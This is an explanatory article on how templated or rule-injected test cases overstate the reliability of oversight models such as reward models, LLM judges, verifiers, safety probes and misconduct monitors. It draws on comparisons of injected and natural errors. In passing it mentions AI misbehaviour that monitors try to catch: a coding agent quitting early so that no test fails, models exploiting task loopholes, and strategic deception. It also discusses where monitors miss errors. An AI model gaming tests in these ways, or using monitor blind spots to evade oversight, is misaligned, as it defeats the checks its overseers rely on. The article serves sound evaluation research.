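# Why templated synthetic test sets overstate how reliable oversight models are

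## What oversight models are and how their accuracy is measured

An oversight model is an AI model that grades, checks or monitors the output of another AI model. Developers need oversight models because language models produce far more text and code than people can read, both in training and in use. To find out how far they can trust an oversight model, developers usually run it on a test set, a collection of cases with known correct verdicts. A program generates the cases in a templated test set, either by filling slots in fixed patterns or by introducing errors into correct answers according to a fixed rule, such as changing one number in a solution. Oversight models often score higher on these cases than on the mistakes models make when attempting the task. A high score on a templated test set can therefore lead developers to underestimate how many errors the oversight model will miss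 in use.

### Kinds of oversight model

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single numerical score for the answer's quality. Its best-known use is in training, where the model being trained (the policy) produces answers and the training procedure pushes it towards higher-scoring ones. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also lists data filtering and best-of-N sampling, in which a system draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

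Most reward models score a solution as a whole, but a process reward model scores each step, so training can reward a sound step in a solution that later goes wrong. Accuracy at one kind of scoring does not guarantee accuracy at the other, so *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) recommends a step-level score alongside the usual accuracy on final answers.

A language model judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to grade. It can compare two chatbots' replies where no answer key exists. It can also look for misconduct, such as a coding agent quitting a program early so that no test can fail. In that role it is called a monitor. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors.

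Answer verifiers compare an answer with something already known to be right. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses four: exact string matching, a mathematics program that recognises equivalent expressions, execution of code against test cases, and a small Llama model that receives the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer and outputs yes or no. Only the last is strictly a model, but all four supply rewards in training and marks in evaluation. Most open reasoning models now rely on training with such verdicts, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors.

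A safety classifier decides whether a request or reply is dangerous, so that the service can block it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) presents one that guards Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, against attempts to get round its safety training. A probe is a small classifier that can do similar work far more cheaply. Its input is the monitored model's hidden activations, the internal numbers the model computes anyway as it processes text. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of a language model doing the same task. Google has since deployed probes of this sort on Gemini.

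"Grader" is a short name for any of these when the task is to score or accept an answer. Names in the literature are inconsistent. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models and the automatic metrics long used to evaluate generated text are the same sort of classifier, which separate research communities developed under different names. Fewer than a tenth of the citations in Gehrmann's sample crossed between fields.

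### What the scores measure

Pairwise accuracy is the usual measure for reward models. Each test case has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, and accuracy is the share of cases in which the reward model rates the better answer higher. Guessing yields 50%. Most of RewardBench 2 uses one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing yields 25%, and a score of 70% is much more impressive there than on pairs.

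Pairs suit reward models because developers commonly train them on pairs, using the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns scores into probabilities:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores the reward model gives to two answers to the same prompt. The predicted probability that a rater prefers A depends only on the difference between the scores. It is 50% when they are equal, 73% when A scores one point higher, and 88% when A scores two points higher. Training adjusts the reward model so that the answers raters preferred get high probabilities.

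The formula does not fix a zero point, because adding five to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A reward model can therefore rank pairs very well and still offer no sensible cut-off between acceptable and unacceptable answers. Gehrmann criticizes reward model benchmarks for overlooking this calibration problem. The criticism is a little unfair to RewardBench 2, which compares the size of score differences in one subset, on questions with several correct answers.

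Monitors, verifiers and safety classifiers have to reach a verdict on one case at a time, and they can go wrong in two ways. The missed error rate is the share of bad outputs that the grader accepts. The false alarm rate is the share of good outputs that it rejects. As formulas:

missed error rate = bad outputs accepted / all bad outputs

false alarm rate = good outputs rejected / all good outputs

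Yang and colleagues use the same pair and treat misbehaviour as the positive class, so they count a missed error as a false negative. Gupta and Joshi count it as a false positive because they treat a correct answer as the positive class. Anyone comparing figures across papers has to check which convention each paper uses.

The two rates can differ widely for the same grader. In results Gupta and Joshi collected on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker missed no errors but rejected 10.4% of correct answers. A language model verifier missed 33.6% of errors and rejected 16.2% of correct answers. Which rate matters more depends on the job. A filter on a busy chat service handles mostly innocent requests, so Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

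Many graders compute a suspicion score and then apply a threshold to it. A stricter threshold catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of errors caught against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly drawn bad output gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly drawn good one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

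The area under the curve summarizes performance across all thresholds, so it does not measure performance at the one in use. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studied safety probes whose thresholds stayed fixed while the underlying model received benign updates. The area barely changed, but the false alarm rate at the fixed threshold shifted, and a check based on the area missed most of the resulting failures.

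Averages across datasets can also hide large failures. The simplest linear probe in Kramár and colleagues' comparison had a weighted test error of 6.18% over nine datasets, yet it missed 99.13% of the attacks inside very long prompts. Every overall score depends on how the test cases are weighted, even when nobody chose the weights, because a plain average weights each kind of case by how many there are.

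### Where test cases come from

Test cases come from three sources. A program can generate them from rules, a language model can write them when instructed to produce or disguise a failure, or researchers can collect them from real attempts at the task by a model or a person. The term "synthetic" covers the first two.

Kramár and colleagues used all three kinds of test case. For the rule-made cases, they took attack prompts curated by security experts and applied a list of known jailbreaks, which are manipulations of a prompt such as appending a fixed string. For the model-written cases, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro turn expert-curated attacks into narratives. For the collected cases, they removed personal details from ordinary user traffic.

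Miss rates varied widely with the source of the test cases. The probe that the team selected for further work missed 2.41% of the rule-made jailbreaks and 42.46% of the narratives. But the rule-made cases were not easier for every grader. An early design from AlphaEvolve, an automated search system, missed 42.28% of them and 28.07% of the narratives.

Some test cases are only partly synthetic. Yang and colleagues obtained biased reasoning by planting misleading cues in questions and letting a model answer them. When the model followed a cue to a wrong answer, the failure came from a real attempt, though under conditions the researchers had arranged.

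Rule-made cases are popular because they are easy to label and to produce in large numbers. A program that changes a 7 into a 9 can record the line on which it did so. Labeling realistic failures takes far more work. For cases in which a model exploits loopholes in its task, Yang and colleagues had two domain experts review each candidate and kept it only if both agreed. A program can also turn one correct solution containing twenty numbers into twenty faulty ones, and into many more if it varies the size of the change.

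Real failures can be very rare. The trade publication IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its internal coding runs over five months. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, and about 1,000 triggered a moderate one, many because staff were deliberately provoking the system. That is at most about one alert in ten thousand runs. The true number of failures could be higher, since the count includes only what the monitor flagged. Even so, a researcher who wants a few thousand confirmed cases will not get them this way.

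For some failures, even a plentiful supply of examples would not help much. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception or as honesty. Apparent deception in real use is often at least as hard to label as staged deception, because more rival explanations fit it. They also think it quite possible that current models never deceive strategically in natural settings.

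### Why one grader can have two scores

An invented example shows how the choice of test cases affects a score. A grader checks arithmetic solutions, and every wrong solution contains exactly one of three errors. The weights in the table are each error's share of all wrong solutions.

| Error type | Share the grader catches | Weight in the test | Weight in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped number | 99% | 0.9 | 0.3 |
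| Skipped case | 70% | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Unjustified assumption | 55% | 0 | 0.3 |

Swapped numbers dominate the test because a program can make them easily. The grader's score on the test is 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 70 + 0 × 55 = 96.1%. In real use it is 0.3 × 99 + 0.4 × 70 + 0.3 × 55 = 74.2%. The missed error rate goes from 3.9% to 25.8%, more than six times as high, with no change in the grader at all. (Correct solutions play no part in this score. To include them, add a fourth row whose accuracy is one minus the false alarm rate.)

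The example so far assumes that the grader catches each type of error at the same rate in testing and in use. If real errors are harder to spot than injected ones of the same type, the grader might catch only 90% of swapped numbers, 60% of skipped cases and 50% of unjustified assumptions in use. Its score in use would then fall to 66.0%, and the gap to its test score would widen to 30.1 points.

To see where those points come from, put the 74.2% between the two scores. It combines the accuracies from the test with the weights from real use:

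96.1 − 66.0 = (96.1 − 74.2) + (74.2 − 66.0) = 21.9 + 8.2

The same step works for any number of error types. Write each score as a sum of weight times accuracy, then subtract and add the sum that pairs use weights with test accuracies. The result is an identity, true whatever the numbers are (Σ means a sum over all error types):

score gap = Σ (test weight − use weight) × test accuracy + Σ use weight × (test accuracy − use accuracy)

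The sum with the difference in weights is the mix term, which arises because the test contains the wrong proportions of error types. The sum with the difference in accuracies is the difficulty term, which arises because errors of the same type are easier in the test than in use. A developer who knows the weights in use can remove the mix term by reweighting existing results, provided that the test contains every type. Reweighting cannot correct the difficulty term, which requires more realistic test cases.

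Either term can be negative. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which is about testing language models rather than graders, describes evaluation prompts as "a deliberately distorted slice of possible inputs", picked because they are likely to elicit failures. A grader test whose cases were picked the same way would make the grader look worse than it is.

Demographers have used this arithmetic for decades. In 1955, the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for splitting the difference between two populations' death rates into a part due to their composition, such as their ages, and a part due to different death rates within each group (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025, *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*). Machine learning researchers have since made similar splits. For example, *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) separated the accuracy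 gap between two versions of an image test set into an effect of how the images were selected and a remainder.

The split depends somewhat on the order of the steps. The identity above changes the weights first and then the accuracies. Reversing the order in the example gives a mix term of 21.0 and a difficulty term of 9.1. Kitagawa's two-part method averages the two orders and gives about 21.5 and 8.7. The total is 30.1 each time. For this reason, *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) treats a similar breakdown as a rough ranking of what to examine first, which seems appropriate here too.

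A type of error that the test omits altogether causes more trouble. The test contains no unjustified assumptions, so the 55% in the table cannot have come from it. If the grader would catch 80% of injected ones, the mix term drops to 14.4 points and the difficulty term rises to 15.7, but nobody could detect this from the test results. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) makes the general point that accuracies can be compared only on kinds of cases common to both settings. Its method gives cases that are rare or absent in the original data a separate term. A missing type affects the real score only through how common it is in use and how often the grader catches it there, and measuring either requires cases from outside the test.

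Use weights are also hard to get. OpenAI has used WildChat, a public collection of chat logs, to try to predict how often its deployed models fail in various ways. The predictions preserved much of the difference between rare and common failures, and 95% of them were within a factor of about eleven (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the observed rate. That is useful for comparing failures whose frequencies differ a thousandfold, but much too coarse to distinguish a weight of 0.3 from a weight of 0.1.

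## Errors inserted by rule compared with errors that really occur

A rule for making errors changes one thing in correct material. Software engineers call the rule a mutation operator and the damaged program a mutant. *What Do RTL Repair Benchmarks Actually Measure?* (Zhu and Ranawat, 2026) lists the operators behind RTLRepairBench, a test set of broken hardware code. They replace a plus sign with a minus sign, turn "equal" into "not equal" or "and" into "or", swap the two outcomes of a conditional, or change a constant by one. Equivalent rules for prose replace one name or number with another or insert the word "not".

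Errors inserted by rule tend to be easy to spot, for reasons that have little to do with how serious they are. Suppose a correct solution to a school problem says that four boxes of six eggs make 24 eggs, and that 19 are left after 5 break. A rule changes the 24 to 27 and leaves the rest as it was. A grader can now catch the error by checking either 4 × 6 or 27 − 5. Someone who really thought there were 27 eggs would have gone on to write 22, so only the first check would catch the error. Someone who misread the question and gave the number of broken eggs might not have written a single false line.

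Rule-made errors still vary a lot in difficulty. In RTLRepairBench, 374 of the 459 test cases contain errors that an ordinary code checker flags, such as a deleted semicolon. The other 85 pass the checker but behave wrongly. Zhu and Ranawat asked language models to repair both kinds. Six models that fixed at least 87.7% of the flagged errors fixed between 10.6% and 75.3% of the behavioural ones. An average over all 459 cases would mostly reflect the flagged errors, so the mix term from the previous section also applies within a single test set.

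### Real and injected bugs in the same circuits

Scores on injected and natural errors are hard to compare fairly because the two sets of cases usually differ in many other ways. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) tested five language models as code reviewers on 100 injected bugs and 50 real pull requests (proposed changes to a program). They used the F1 score, which combines the share of bugs a reviewer finds with the share of its reports that are right. The best reviewer scored 0.847 on the injected bugs and 0.066 on the pull requests.

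Some of this drop may be due to length, since the median injected case was 5 lines long and the median pull request was 117. The answer key for the pull requests was also crude. It treated every passage that a bug fix removed or changed as the location of a bug, although such fixes often include unrelated tidying. The same reviewer scored 0.364 on a separate benchmark of 50 real pull requests with human-curated answers. That benchmark also used different projects and a different judge, but the result suggests that much of the drop came from the answer key.

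Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, ran a much better controlled comparison. It used register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes what a circuit does on each clock tick. A reviewer receives a specification and one module, and judges whether the module is correct or buggy without running it. For 42 designs, the comparison included a correct module, a version with a real bug and a version with an injected bug. The real bugs were in failed attempts by Qwen2.5-Coder models to write the module. The injected bugs were single-operator mutants of the correct module. Both kinds of bug came from Zhu and Ranawat's collection.

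Twelve language models reviewed every version, which gives 12 × 42 = 504 verdicts for each cell of the table.

| | Set with real bugs | Set with injected bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy modules accepted | 28 of 504 (5.6%) | 9 of 504 (1.8%) |
| Correct modules rejected | 111 of 504 (22.0%) | 104 of 504 (20.6%) |

The models missed real bugs at about three times the rate they missed mutants. Ten of the twelve models missed fewer mutants than real bugs. GPT-4.1 missed one of each, and Gemini 3.8 Flash missed one mutant and no real bugs. The result does not depend on the weakest reviewer, Llama 3.3 70B, which accounted for 9 of the 28 misses on real bugs and 4 of the 9 on mutants. The other eleven models had 19 misses on real bugs and 5 on mutants.

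The false alarm rates hardly differ, as expected, because both sets contain the same correct modules. The models judged this identical code twice, so the difference of 7 verdicts between the false alarm totals is a useful check on noise. The totals for missed bugs differed by 19.

Overall accuracy was 86.2% on the set with real bugs and 88.8% on the set with mutants. These figures were close despite the threefold difference in missed bugs because most errors in both sets were false alarms. Someone who looked only at accuracy might therefore have concluded that the mutants were a fair substitute for real bugs.

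Mahmud suggests that a mutant differs from correct code in one visible symbol, while a bug written by a language model sits in code that the model generated to look right. The results by operator fit this only partly. Across all 50 mutants, the reviewers missed 10 of 600 cases. Six of these misses were modules with the two outcomes of a conditional swapped, which the reviewers missed 5.0% of the time. They missed none of the 132 cases with a swapped "and" or "or". A test set made entirely of swapped conditionals might therefore have looked about as hard as the real bugs, although six misses are too few to be sure.

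The finding depends on only 19 verdicts, because the reviewers caught nearly everything in both sets. All twelve models judged the same 42 designs, so one unusually hard bug can produce up to twelve misses. Mahmud reports p < 0.001 for the pooled difference, but the test treats the 504 verdicts as independent, which overstates the evidence. No individual model's difference in accuracy was statistically significant after correction for the number of models tested. The modules are short, their reference solutions may be in the reviewers' training data, and the real bugs all come from one family of code generators. The direction of the effect seems fairly secure, but the factor of three could easily be two or five in other settings.

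### Wrong labels and wrong reasons

Natural errors are harder to label than injected ones because labeling them requires a test oracle, a method for deciding whether a real attempt is wrong. Mahmud's oracle was a set of simulations that compared each module's outputs with those of a reference.

The oracle was sometimes wrong. In an initial set of 120 designs, reviewers seemed especially weak at catching bugs from a fine-tuned code generator, since most missed 30% to 50% of them. Mahmud traced all of these misses to three modules whose logic matched the reference exactly. Reviewers were right to accept these modules, which failed the comparison only because they contained explicit time delays that made their outputs reach the simulator late. Three more modules had failed only because of how the simulator handles the first moments of a run. Together, the six modules accounted for 59 of the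 118 misses in the initial set.

Mahmud dropped the six designs and reported the main results on the other 114. Nine of the twelve reviewers caught every remaining bug from the fine-tuned generator. Two of the dropped designs also had a mutant, so they would otherwise have entered the matched comparison and could have added as many as 24 false misses to the 28. Those misses would have made the gap between real and injected bugs look much larger, for a reason unrelated to the reviewers.

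Zhu and Ranawat ran into the same difficulty when they had GPT-5.5 repair 79 behavioural mutants with and without the specification. When the simulation compared outputs starting from the first clock cycle, the specification seemed to hurt, with the success rate falling from 75.9% without it to 64.6% with it. When the comparison skipped that cycle, the specification helped, raising the rate from 91.1% to 98.7%.

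A model can also reach a correct verdict by luck. On the 114 designs, GPT-4.1 missed only 1.8% of bugs but rejected 58.8% of correct modules. A reviewer that calls most code buggy will catch most bugs whether or not it understands them. Mahmud therefore checked the explanations behind all 1,309 correct detections. Two language models compared each explanation with the known defect, a third settled disagreements, and a person checked every explanation the models had labelled false.

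About 94% of the explanations named the real defect. The models labelled 50 as describing a defect that did not exist, and the human check agreed on 48. In one of these, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both flagged a module that had the wrong kind of reset, but they identified legal syntax as the defect and never mentioned the reset. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy modules and correctly explained only 41%. The missed error rate can therefore make a weak grader look far more reliable than it is, even on natural errors. The audit did not cover the mutants, so it is unclear whether reviewers explain injected bugs any better.

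### Matching injected errors to natural ones

Test designers can choose edit rules that imitate real mistakes. *What Bugs Do Prolog Students Write?* (2026) presents a tool that weights its rules by how often students make each kind of error in Prolog, a logic programming language. In 16,000 programs that the tool damaged, most error categories were within 2 percentage points of their share among students' bugs. The largest mismatch involved the cut, a command that stops a program from looking for further solutions. Mistakes with it made up 6.93% of the students' bugs and 1.30% of the synthetic ones.

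Such weighting can shrink the mix term but not the difficulty term. The best evidence on the difficulty term comes from an attempt to train models to correct themselves. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained three small models on two tasks, multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. They put one to four wrong steps into a fifth of the training solutions and followed each wrong step with the phrase "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the right step. The models learned to produce the phrase and the correction, but training excluded the wrong step so that they would not learn to make errors.

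Wu and colleagues based their multiplication errors on the mistakes of models they had trained only on correct solutions, and wrote six edit rules to imitate them. In addition steps, half of the injected errors added or dropped a carry. The other rules changed one digit at random, changed one digit slightly, changed two neighbouring digits, or shifted the result by a random amount of up to 10 or up to 100.

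The injected errors closely resembled the natural ones. For each model, the team collected 100 multiplication solutions with natural errors, stopped each one just before its first wrong step, and drew 10,000 injected errors for that step. The draws included the model's exact error in 95.3% of cases for Qwen2.5, 96.0% for Llama 3.2 and 99.0% for Gemma 3. Matching once in 10,000 draws is a lenient test, but in about 70% of the Qwen2.5 cases, the injector gave the exact error a probability above 15%, which is high when so many wrong numbers are possible.

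Wu and colleagues then cut solutions off right after the first error, whether injected or natural, and let the trained models continue. They counted an error as recognised if the model wrote the phrase, and as corrected if the next step was right.

| Model and task | Outcome | Injected errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Recognised | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Corrected | 99% | 40% |
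| Gemma 3, multiplication | Recognised | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | Recognised | 94% | 8% |

When Qwen2.5 failed to correct a natural multiplication error, it repeated the error a quarter of the time. Wu and colleagues wondered whether the model struggled because checking a multiplication step is about as hard as doing it. They chose Sudoku as the second task because its moves are trivial to check, and recognition fell even further.

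A different mix of error types could hardly explain falls this large. Gemma 3 failed to recognise 17% of injected multiplication errors and 80% of natural ones. Suppose that every type of error was exactly as hard to recognise in both groups, so that only the proportions differed. Let R be the largest factor by which any type was more common among natural errors than among injected ones. Then

natural miss rate = Σ natural share × miss rate of type ≤ R × Σ injected share × miss rate of type = R × injected miss rate

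So R would have to be at least 0.80 / 0.17, or about 4.7. At least one type of error would have to be nearly five times as common in the model's own work as in the injector's, and nearly all the misses would have to come from such types. Carry errors can't be one of these types in addition problems, because they already make up half of the errors injected there. Wu and colleagues wrote their rules to match real mistakes, so a mismatch this large seems unlikely. The difficulty term probably accounts for most of the fall.

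The most likely reason is that injected and natural errors occur at different steps. The injector picks steps at random, and the model could have done most of them correctly. Natural errors cluster at steps that are hard for the model, both to do and to check. Treating "wrong digit at a hard step" as a separate error type would move some of the loss from the difficulty term to the mix term, but this would be of little use to a test designer who didn't know in advance which steps are hard.

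The drops in performance are probably larger than an ordinary grader would show, for two reasons. The models had trained on injected errors, so some of the drop came from meeting unfamiliar errors. Each model was also checking errors from another model with the same starting point and presumably the same weaknesses. In Mahmud's comparison, the reviewers came from different model families than the generator and had no special training on mutants, and the missed error rate rose by less than 4 points. The tasks and the models' abilities differ too much to attribute the contrast to any one cause.

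### Edited solutions and sampled solutions

Two benchmarks for process reward models offer a larger but much less controlled comparison. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBench* by having GPT-4o add a specified kind of flaw to correct step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. GPT-4o did not follow strict edit rules, but the method is similar in that it adds one planned flaw to correct material and leaves the rest largely intact. The flaws include redundant steps, steps that contradict each other and missing conditions. The benchmark has 6,216 cases with an average of 13.4 steps. Volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and judged over 92% of the edits correct and reasonable.

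*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses errors that models made on their own rather than planted ones. Twelve open models attempted problems ranging from primary school to Olympiad level, and people with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the earliest wrong step in each solution. The benchmark has 3,400 cases. For the hardest group of problems, 51.8% of the solutions that reached the right final answer still contained a wrong step, so a correct answer was a poor guide to correct reasoning. The team kept a solution only if three annotators agreed on it, and discarded about 30%. The discarded solutions were probably harder to judge, so even these natural errors may be easier to detect than the full range that models make.

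The table includes the five process reward models that appear in both papers, plus two general-purpose language models, QwQ-32B-Preview and GPT-4o, that both teams prompted to act as graders. The last column covers only the ProcessBench problems from the MATH dataset, which PRMBench also draws on.

| Grader | PRMBench | ProcessBench, average | ProcessBench, MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd 7B | 47.0 | 31.5 | 29.5 |
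| RLHFlow Mistral 8B | 54.4 | 28.4 | 33.4 |
| RLHFlow DeepSeek 8B | 54.2 | 26.6 | 33.8 |
| Skywork 1.5B | 61.1 | 36.4 | 48.0 |
| Skywork 7B | 65.1 | 42.1 | 53.6 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 63.6 | 71.5 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4o | 66.8 | 61.9 | 63.6 |

All five reward models score lower on ProcessBench than on PRMBench, but this is not evidence that natural errors are harder to detect, because the two scores measure different things. PRMBench evaluates every step separately and takes a weighted sum of two F1 scores, one for wrong steps and one for right steps. Random guessing scores 50, so Math-Shepherd's 47.0 is worse than guessing. ProcessBench takes the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on flawed solutions, where the grader must identify the first wrong step, and one on sound solutions, where it must report no error. A grader that approves everything therefore scores zero.

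Comparing graders within a column is safer. Skywork 1.5B is only 2.5 points behind QwQ on the edited solutions, but more than 30 points behind on sampled solutions to MATH problems. Someone who relied on PRMBench to choose between them might have picked the small, cheap reward model and found it much weaker on sampled solutions. There are other explanations for some of this. PRMBench penalises redundancy, which ProcessBench does not count as an error, although the gap is still only 3.3 points on the PRMBench categories that concern plain correctness. Zheng and colleagues also gave QwQ the benefit of a majority vote over eight attempts. The Skywork figures need some caution too, since Song and colleagues report 65.1 for the 7B model in their main results and 36.2 in a later comparison, without explaining the difference.

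Planted errors are not necessarily easy for strong graders to find. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 on ProcessBench but 68.8 on a subset of PRMBench's edited solutions, where people scored 83.8. The two benchmarks use different metrics, so this comparison does not support a firm conclusion. Errors written by models are also not clearly subtler than those made by rule. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) could not establish a difference between bugs written by language models and those made by a standard mutation tool.

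### Earlier evidence from software testing and summarization

Software engineers have argued about artificial errors for decades. According to *GateTruth* (2026), mutation testing began when DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward proposed inserting faults into a program and measuring the fraction that its tests detect, called the mutation score. The method is useful only if tests that detect inserted faults also detect real ones.

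In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), Just, Jalali and colleagues found that tests that detected more mutants also tended to detect more real faults, even after allowing for how much of the program the tests ran. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) summarizes this work and earlier studies, one of which found that faults planted by hand could make tests look worse than they were. Artificial errors can therefore bias a score in either direction, depending on who or what makes them.

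Papadakis and colleagues later objected that larger test sets catch more mutants and more real faults. Once they controlled for the number of tests, the correlation between mutation scores and the detection of real faults was weak. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) cites this result as a reason to treat the score as a contested proxy. *FlyCatcher* (2026), however, still justifies evaluating on mutants by citing a strong correlation with real errors.

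Some of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) analysed almost 15 million mutants and a set of past fixes for serious faults, and found evidence that mutants are coupled with real faults. Roughly, this means that a test written to catch the mutant would also have caught the fault. Coupling makes mutants good prompts for new tests, but it does not make the mutation score a good estimate of the share of real faults that a test suite will catch.

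Researchers can also measure directly how closely a mutant resembles a real bug. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) uses the Ochiai coefficient, which divides the number of tests that fail on both the mutant and the bug by the square root of the product of the numbers that fail on each. If 10 tests fail on the mutant, 40 fail on the bug and 10 fail on both, the coefficient is 10 / √(10 × 40) = 0.5. A value of 1 means that the same tests fail on both. Someone testing graders could use a panel of graders in place of the tests and check whether the same graders miss an injected error and its natural counterpart.

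A test can also rank graders correctly but get their error rates wrong. In Mahmud's matched comparison, the twelve reviewers ranked in nearly the same order of accuracy on real bugs as on mutants. This similarity is weaker evidence for using mutants because half of each accuracy score came from the same correct modules. A developer who wants to know how many bugs will get through also needs accurate error rates.

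FactCC, one of the first trained checkers for summaries, had the same problem. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* as a classifier that judges whether a claim agrees with the article it summarizes. To train it, they took sentences from news articles and applied rules that swapped names, numbers or pronouns, or negated the sentence. On summaries written by real models, FactCC did better than classifiers trained on general-purpose inference data, so training on rule-made errors did help.

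Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, compared synthetic errors with those that summarization models make. The models' errors differed greatly between datasets. Simple synthetic errors did not reflect the ones that models made on XSum, a collection of one-sentence news summaries that reword their sources heavily. Training a checker on summaries in which people had marked the errors worked better than training it on synthetic data.

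## Test failures produced by instructing a language model

To avoid crude edit rules, researchers can have a language model write the failures by telling it to give a wrong answer, play a weak student or lie. This improves the text, because a model can carry a mistake through the rest of a solution, so that no line contradicts the one before it, and can word the same mistake in many ways. The cases are sometimes harder too, as Gemini's narratives were for the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected.

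An instruction has less effect on why and where a failure happens. A model that gets a sum wrong on request usually knows the right answer and has to choose where to depart from it, whereas accidental failures happen where the task is hard for the model. Better-worded instructions alone are therefore unlikely to remove the difficulty term, which apparently remained even when errors were closely matched in Wu and colleagues' experiment.

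### Questions that look better and are easier

The best evidence on what improves comes from test questions for language models rather than test cases for graders. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo recreate parts of two human-written reading tests. CondaQA tests whether a model understands what a negated statement implies, and DROP's questions require counting or arithmetic over a passage. Both include small edits that change the right answer, such as a CondaQA edit that turns a guitar that survived a fire into one that burned.

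With the team's first prompts, written from scratch, only 37.5% of the CondaQA questions and 25% of the DROP questions followed the guidelines. The team then had the model write eight questions per passage and keep the first one that passed a series of automatic checks, which raised the shares to 72.8% for CondaQA and 88.7% for DROP. In an earlier trial sample of 16, all the questions from the final DROP prompt had followed the guidelines, so small samples can overstate how well a prompt works.

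Sixteen language researchers compared generated items with human-written ones and preferred the generated items in five of six categories, though often narrowly. Gill and colleagues think this is because the generated items were simpler and followed the guidelines more closely, while human writers added flourishes.

Five language models then answered both versions. The CondaQA figures in the table are the percentage of bundles (one question asked about four versions of a passage) in which the model got every answer right. The DROP figures measure how much the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the right answer.

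| Model | CondaQA, human-written | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human-written | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 39.5 | 45.5 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 37.2 | 47.7 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 41.9 | 52.3 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51.2 | 36.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 39.5 | 38.6 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every model did better on the generated DROP questions, and three of the five did clearly better on the generated CondaQA bundles. Llama did worse on the generated CondaQA bundles, falling from the best of the five to the worst. That would be alarming for anyone who uses generated tests to choose between models, but the samples were small. The percentages are consistent with 43 human-written bundles and 44 generated ones, so Llama's drop amounts to about six bundles and could be due to chance.

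The DROP gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the human-written questions in this comparison were unusually hard. On the larger set from which they came, o3-mini scored 84.3 and Llama 70.9. Compared with those scores, o3-mini's advantage on the generated questions falls from 16.6 points to 6.6, and Llama's from 24.1 to 3.7. The team also dropped generated questions on which human annotators disagreed about the answer, which may have removed some of the harder ones.

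Even so, reviewers who knew the field found the generated items at least as good as the originals and could not tell that they were easier. Gill and colleagues suggest that the detailed prompts and checks that made the questions valid may also have made them easy. Someone who reads and approves a set of model-written grader tests has checked the labels and the fluency but has learned little about the difficulty.

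### A generation fault that looked like a finding

The test cases are still worth reading, because a model instructed to write a failure can produce a case that doesn't contain one. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes an example. Ballı had DeepSeek write a faithful answer and a false answer about each of several hundred Turkish texts, and asked three language model judges to tell them apart. One judge, GLM, seemed to struggle with Turkish, with a selection accuracy of about 0.64, compared with 0.96 on an English test set.

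The result held up under every check that Ballı tried, appearing in 50 cases and again in 500. Technical reports on GLM's model family suggested a possible explanation, which was that its training had included little text in languages other than Chinese and English. When Gemini wrote the false answers instead of DeepSeek, GLM's accuracy rose to 1.00, so the problem seemed specific to how GLM handled DeepSeek's false answers.

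Ballı then read the false answers and found that none was usable. Of these, 81.0% were the beginning of a polite opening, such as the Turkish for "of course", cut off after a few letters. Another 12.2% repeated the faithful answer word for word, and the rest were other fragments. The program had limited DeepSeek's answers to five tokens (words or parts of words), the same limit it applied to the judges' one-letter verdicts. Gemini's answers had gone through separate code with no such limit. After Ballı raised the limit to 300 tokens and told DeepSeek to leave out the polite openings, 98.8% of the false answers were valid and GLM's accuracy was 1.00.

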